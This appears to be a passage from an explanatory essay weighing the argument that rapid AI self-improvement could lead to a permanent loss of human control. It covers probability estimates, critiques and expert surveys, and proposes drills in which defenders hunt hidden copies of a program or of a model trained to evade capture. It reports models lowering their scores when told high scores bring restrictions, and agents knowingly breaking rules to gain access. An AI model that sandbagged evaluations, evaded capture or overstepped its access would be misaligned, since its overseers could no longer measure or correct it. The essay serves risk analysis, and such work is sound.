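Stix and colleagues think society will have to stay permanently prepared for a loss of control. They expect it to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause such a loss as soon as something goes wrong. Even perfect alignment would not remove the danger, because ordinary malfunctions could still happen. They recommend giving each system only the access and permissions its task requires, and preparing emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

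### Evidence before the event

Premise 5 depends on several things that people can measure before any loss of control.

One indicator to watch is the number of people AI still needs. In the discussion with Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of workers, and she would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough to keep AI running, and the argument from physical dependence would be much weaker. Cotra and Lee would both also watch the number and quality of humanoid robots. Lee adds that people would remain essential if specialized machines still needed a person for the last 1% of the work, no matter how many such machines there were.

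Drills would provide another kind of evidence. A hospital or bank could run without AI for a day and record what stopped working. If the list grew every year, that would mean switching AI off was becoming less realistic, even if official plans still relied on it. A government could also hide copies of a harmless program on an isolated network and time how long defenders took to find them all.

Failure in such a drill would be strong evidence for premise 5, because people who can't remove a simple program are unlikely to remove a superintelligence. Success would be much weaker evidence against it, since the real opponent might be far more capable. Repeating the drill with each new generation of AI, with the newest model on both sides, would reveal a trend more informative than any single result. If the defenders kept winning by a similar margin, that would be a reason to expect defensive AI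 to keep up. If the hidden copies lasted longer each time, premise 5 would become more plausible well before anyone had lost control.

However, an AI system playing the fugitive might not show its full ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognize when they are being tested, and that some have scored lower when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Organizers would therefore need to train models to evade capture, on networks they could not escape, and compare their results with those of human experts.

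## How likely do supporters and critics think the whole sequence is?

The argument's conclusion requires all five premises, so each can look plausible while the whole sequence remains unlikely. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, the sequence has a chance of 0.8^5, or about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, the sequence has about a 3% chance. One weak premise can also make the sequence unlikely. If four premises have a 90% chance and the fifth has a 10% chance, the sequence has a chance of less than 7%.

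Each figure must be the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. The figure for premise 4, for example, is the chance that systems already far more capable than humans stop following instructions and nobody halts the process in time. It could be much higher or lower than the chance that today's systems escape human control.

### Two replies to the multiplication

One standard reply is that people set these figures too low because they judge each step on its own. Suppose someone thinks two views of AI are equally likely. On one view each of the five steps has a 90% chance, and on the other each has a 10% chance. The chance of the whole sequence is the average of 59% (0.9^5) and almost zero, which is about 30%. Judging each step on its own gives 50% every time, and multiplying those figures gives only 3%. That is too low because if the first steps happen, the first view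 is probably correct, and the later steps become much more likely. The five figures should therefore be 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%.

There is some evidence that forecasters underestimate AI. In late 2025, the median expert in a regular survey predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. This is a reason to raise the figures for premises 1 to 3, but the evidence doesn't show how far to raise them, and it has little bearing on whether people would lose control. Someone who put every step at 95% would get 77% for the whole sequence, and would still need evidence for the 95% at each step.

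The other standard reply is that people could permanently lose control in other ways, such as gradually, without a rapid rise in AI capability. If the five-step sequence has a 10% chance of happening, and other routes have a 10% chance if it doesn't, the total chance of permanent loss of control is 19%. Multiplying the probabilities of the five steps therefore gives a minimum for that chance, provided the probabilities are right.

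A single step can also be met in more than one way. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, sets out six conditions for a fast catastrophe, beginning with the existence of a superintelligent agent. Another is that the agent has the knowledge it needs, either from the start or by acquiring it quickly. If it has a 30% chance of starting with that knowledge and, when it doesn't, a 40% chance of acquiring it quickly, the chance of meeting the condition is 58%. Luuk thinks the fast route to catastrophe usually fails when the agent needs new physical inventions, because experiments take time, but sees more danger when everything it needs is digital.

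### Chalmers's defence

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known philosophical defence of an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His premises are that there will be AI as intelligent as people, that if there is, AI more intelligent than any person will follow, and that if that happens, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, provided that nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

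The argument for the second premise is that people will probably build human-level AI by a method they can improve, so improving that method should produce AI beyond human level. The third premise repeats Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines.

Self-improvement can go very far only if the gains don't shrink too quickly. Chalmers therefore relied on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, the 73rd is about a thousand times as capable as the original. In support of the thesis, Chalmers observed that a fairly small difference in ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents a computer or nothing important.

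The Turing example is good evidence that one increase in ability can bring a large gain, but weak evidence that the gains would continue for 73 generations, after the easy discoveries had run out. In the standard model, the proportionality thesis is roughly the assumption that r is at least 1, which is the point in dispute. None of Chalmers's three premises is about whether people would keep control, so they support only the first half of the Icarus curve argument.

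### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers such claims so unlikely at the outset that they need very strong evidence, not just arguments that such growth is possible or that a few considerations favour it.

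He stresses that the growth must also last. A 1960 model of world population fitted the past well and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The population is actually a little over 8 billion, and its growth is slowing. An accelerating trend in AI could flatten out in the same way.

Thorstad's other main reason is that ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of computer chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on it.

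The chip example is weaker evidence against rapid self-improvement than it appears. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they became about three million times as powerful over those 43 years, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace grew 18-fold. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, their number could have grown far faster than the effort required. This comparison leaves out the increasingly expensive factories that chip-making required, and software may not follow the same pattern.

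The 2026 findings bear most directly on Thorstad's demand for evidence. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, which should make a sceptic think the sequence is more likely. This doesn't settle whether r is above 1, because a one-time speed-up could look the same for a year. It also does little to answer his point about lasting growth, since a doubling in pace is very far from growth through several orders of magnitude. Thorstad also asks what it would mean for an AI system to be a thousand times as intelligent as a person. No one has answered that, and benchmark scores don't measure it.

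### Sixty years without confirmation

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), by the management scholar Mohamed El Louadi, makes a more sweeping objection. El Louadi wrote that sixty years after Good's paper, nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that could not be corrected. He concluded that people should become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe and pay more attention to present harms such as job losses and the concentration of computing power.

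Most of those sixty years are weak evidence, and only the last few test the argument at all. Until recently no AI system could do useful AI research, so no explosion could have begun, whether or not the argument is sound.

One of El Louadi's graphs shows a curve for training loss that he calculated from the growth of computing power and a standard scaling law. The curve falls steadily up to 2025, and because of how he calculated it, it could not have shown a break that would suggest self-improvement. The losses OpenAI has since published show such a break in early 2026, though the company may have been catching up after a stall.

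He also points out that research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. Progress is getting more expensive, but like Naam's figures, this is compatible with either a weak loop or a strong one.

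His central observation still holds in late 2026, because no AI system has gone on improving itself without people. His claims about misalignment look weaker. He took the fact that models flatter users as a sign that they defer to people too much to seek power, but agents knowingly broke rules to gain access in the Hugging Face attack, which is evidence against that. His charge that talk of extinction serves the interests of large companies could be true even if the danger is real.

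### What each estimate is about

People in the field often give a p(doom), their best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that by catastrophe some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. These estimates don't share a definition or time limit, so moderate differences between them may not reflect real disagreement.

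Some recent forecasts are only about capability (premise 1 and part of premise 3) and don't give the probability that people lose control. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given the research milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's report. Mowshowitz gives the research milestone a somewhat under 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and considers it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return that year.

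Christiano's estimates come closest to covering the whole sequence. On 9 September 2026, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote of a "meaningful risk" that rapidly accelerating AI would lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put this risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and described the numbers as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model.

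By 16 November, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the two estimates without a slowdown imply a more than 30% chance that superintelligence would take over if it arrived within the year.

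Geoffrey Hinton's figures are for human extinction, a narrower event than a permanent loss of control. In June 2026, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Hinton believed AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. In September, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk "seems a not unreasonable estimate" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

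*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects extinction estimates that other researchers gave that month. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure can't be compared directly with the others, because his overall estimate might be much lower if he expects governments or companies to act.

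### What surveys find

The most informative recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, conducted in May and June 2026, asked experts for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of all people within five years. They answered separately for slow and rapid AI progress. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
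|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This event only partly overlaps with the argument's conclusion. It would include a pandemic that terrorists designed with AI but not a peaceful, permanent takeover.

In an older and larger survey, from 2023, the question was closer to the argument's conclusion. AI researchers estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, and a minority with very high estimates raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of an AI risk event at Harvard, and the median answer before it began was between 40% and 60%. People who attend such events are probably more worried than most, so results like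 this depend heavily on who answers.

Some widely quoted surveys measure researchers' main worries or policy views rather than their probability estimates. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers said that a threat to human existence was what worried them most. Someone who thinks extinction has a 10% chance could still worry more about a harm that is already happening. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. People can hold that view at almost any level of estimated risk.

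### Do they differ over speed or over control?

Supporters and critics disagree about both the rapid rise in capability and the loss of control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Those who expect AI to replace much human work without transforming the world mostly expect slower progress, so they doubt premises 2 and 3. Those who expect the first country or company with superintelligence to dominate all others accept the rapid rise but think the AI's owners will stay in control, so they reject premise 4. Those who expect human extinction or permanent disempowerment accept the rapid rise and think control will fail.

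Estimates of how fast AI will advance differ widely. In April and May 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave an 80% chance that AI would outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, more than two decades later than the dates Lifland and colleagues consider plausible. Experts also doubted that AI research would speed up sharply. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a 20% chance that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, would grow three times as fast by 2029, while superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, gave 8%. Both surveys predate METR's report on Anthropic, and some respondents would probably answer differently now.

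But views about speed can't fully explain the highest estimates. Someone who shared the median expert's view of the consequences would put the chance of a mass-casualty catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if they were certain progress would be slow and 10% if they were certain it would be rapid, so no view about speed could raise their estimate to 50%. The rest of the difference must come from views about how hard AI is to control, how well people will respond, and whether a loss of control would kill people.

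Views also differ by where researchers work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Staff at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

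The interviewees gave reasons to distrust both company researchers and academics. Company researchers have seen earlier objections proved wrong, but believers are more likely to join those companies, and investors reward bold promises. Academics remember decades of failed predictions about AI, but some said that colleagues might treat them as cranks if they raised the subject. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and they were self-selected, so the interviews are more useful for understanding why the groups disagree than for measuring how much they disagree.

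People can also disagree after seeing the same evidence. Suppose METR's findings are five times as likely if a sustained explosion is coming as they are if it isn't. Someone who thought the chance was 1% should raise it to about 5%, and someone who thought it was 20% should raise it to about 56%. Both would have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them would have grown from 19 percentage points to about 51.

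Christiano changed his mind largely about speed. He used to be the leading defender of a gradual rise, but *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to METR's findings and to hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. More evidence of this kind will arrive, and if there is no automated researcher by the start of 2028, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong. The disagreement over control could last longer, because good behaviour by the systems of 2027 would be consistent with both the view that alignment is working and the fear that it will fail once AI is powerful enough to resist.
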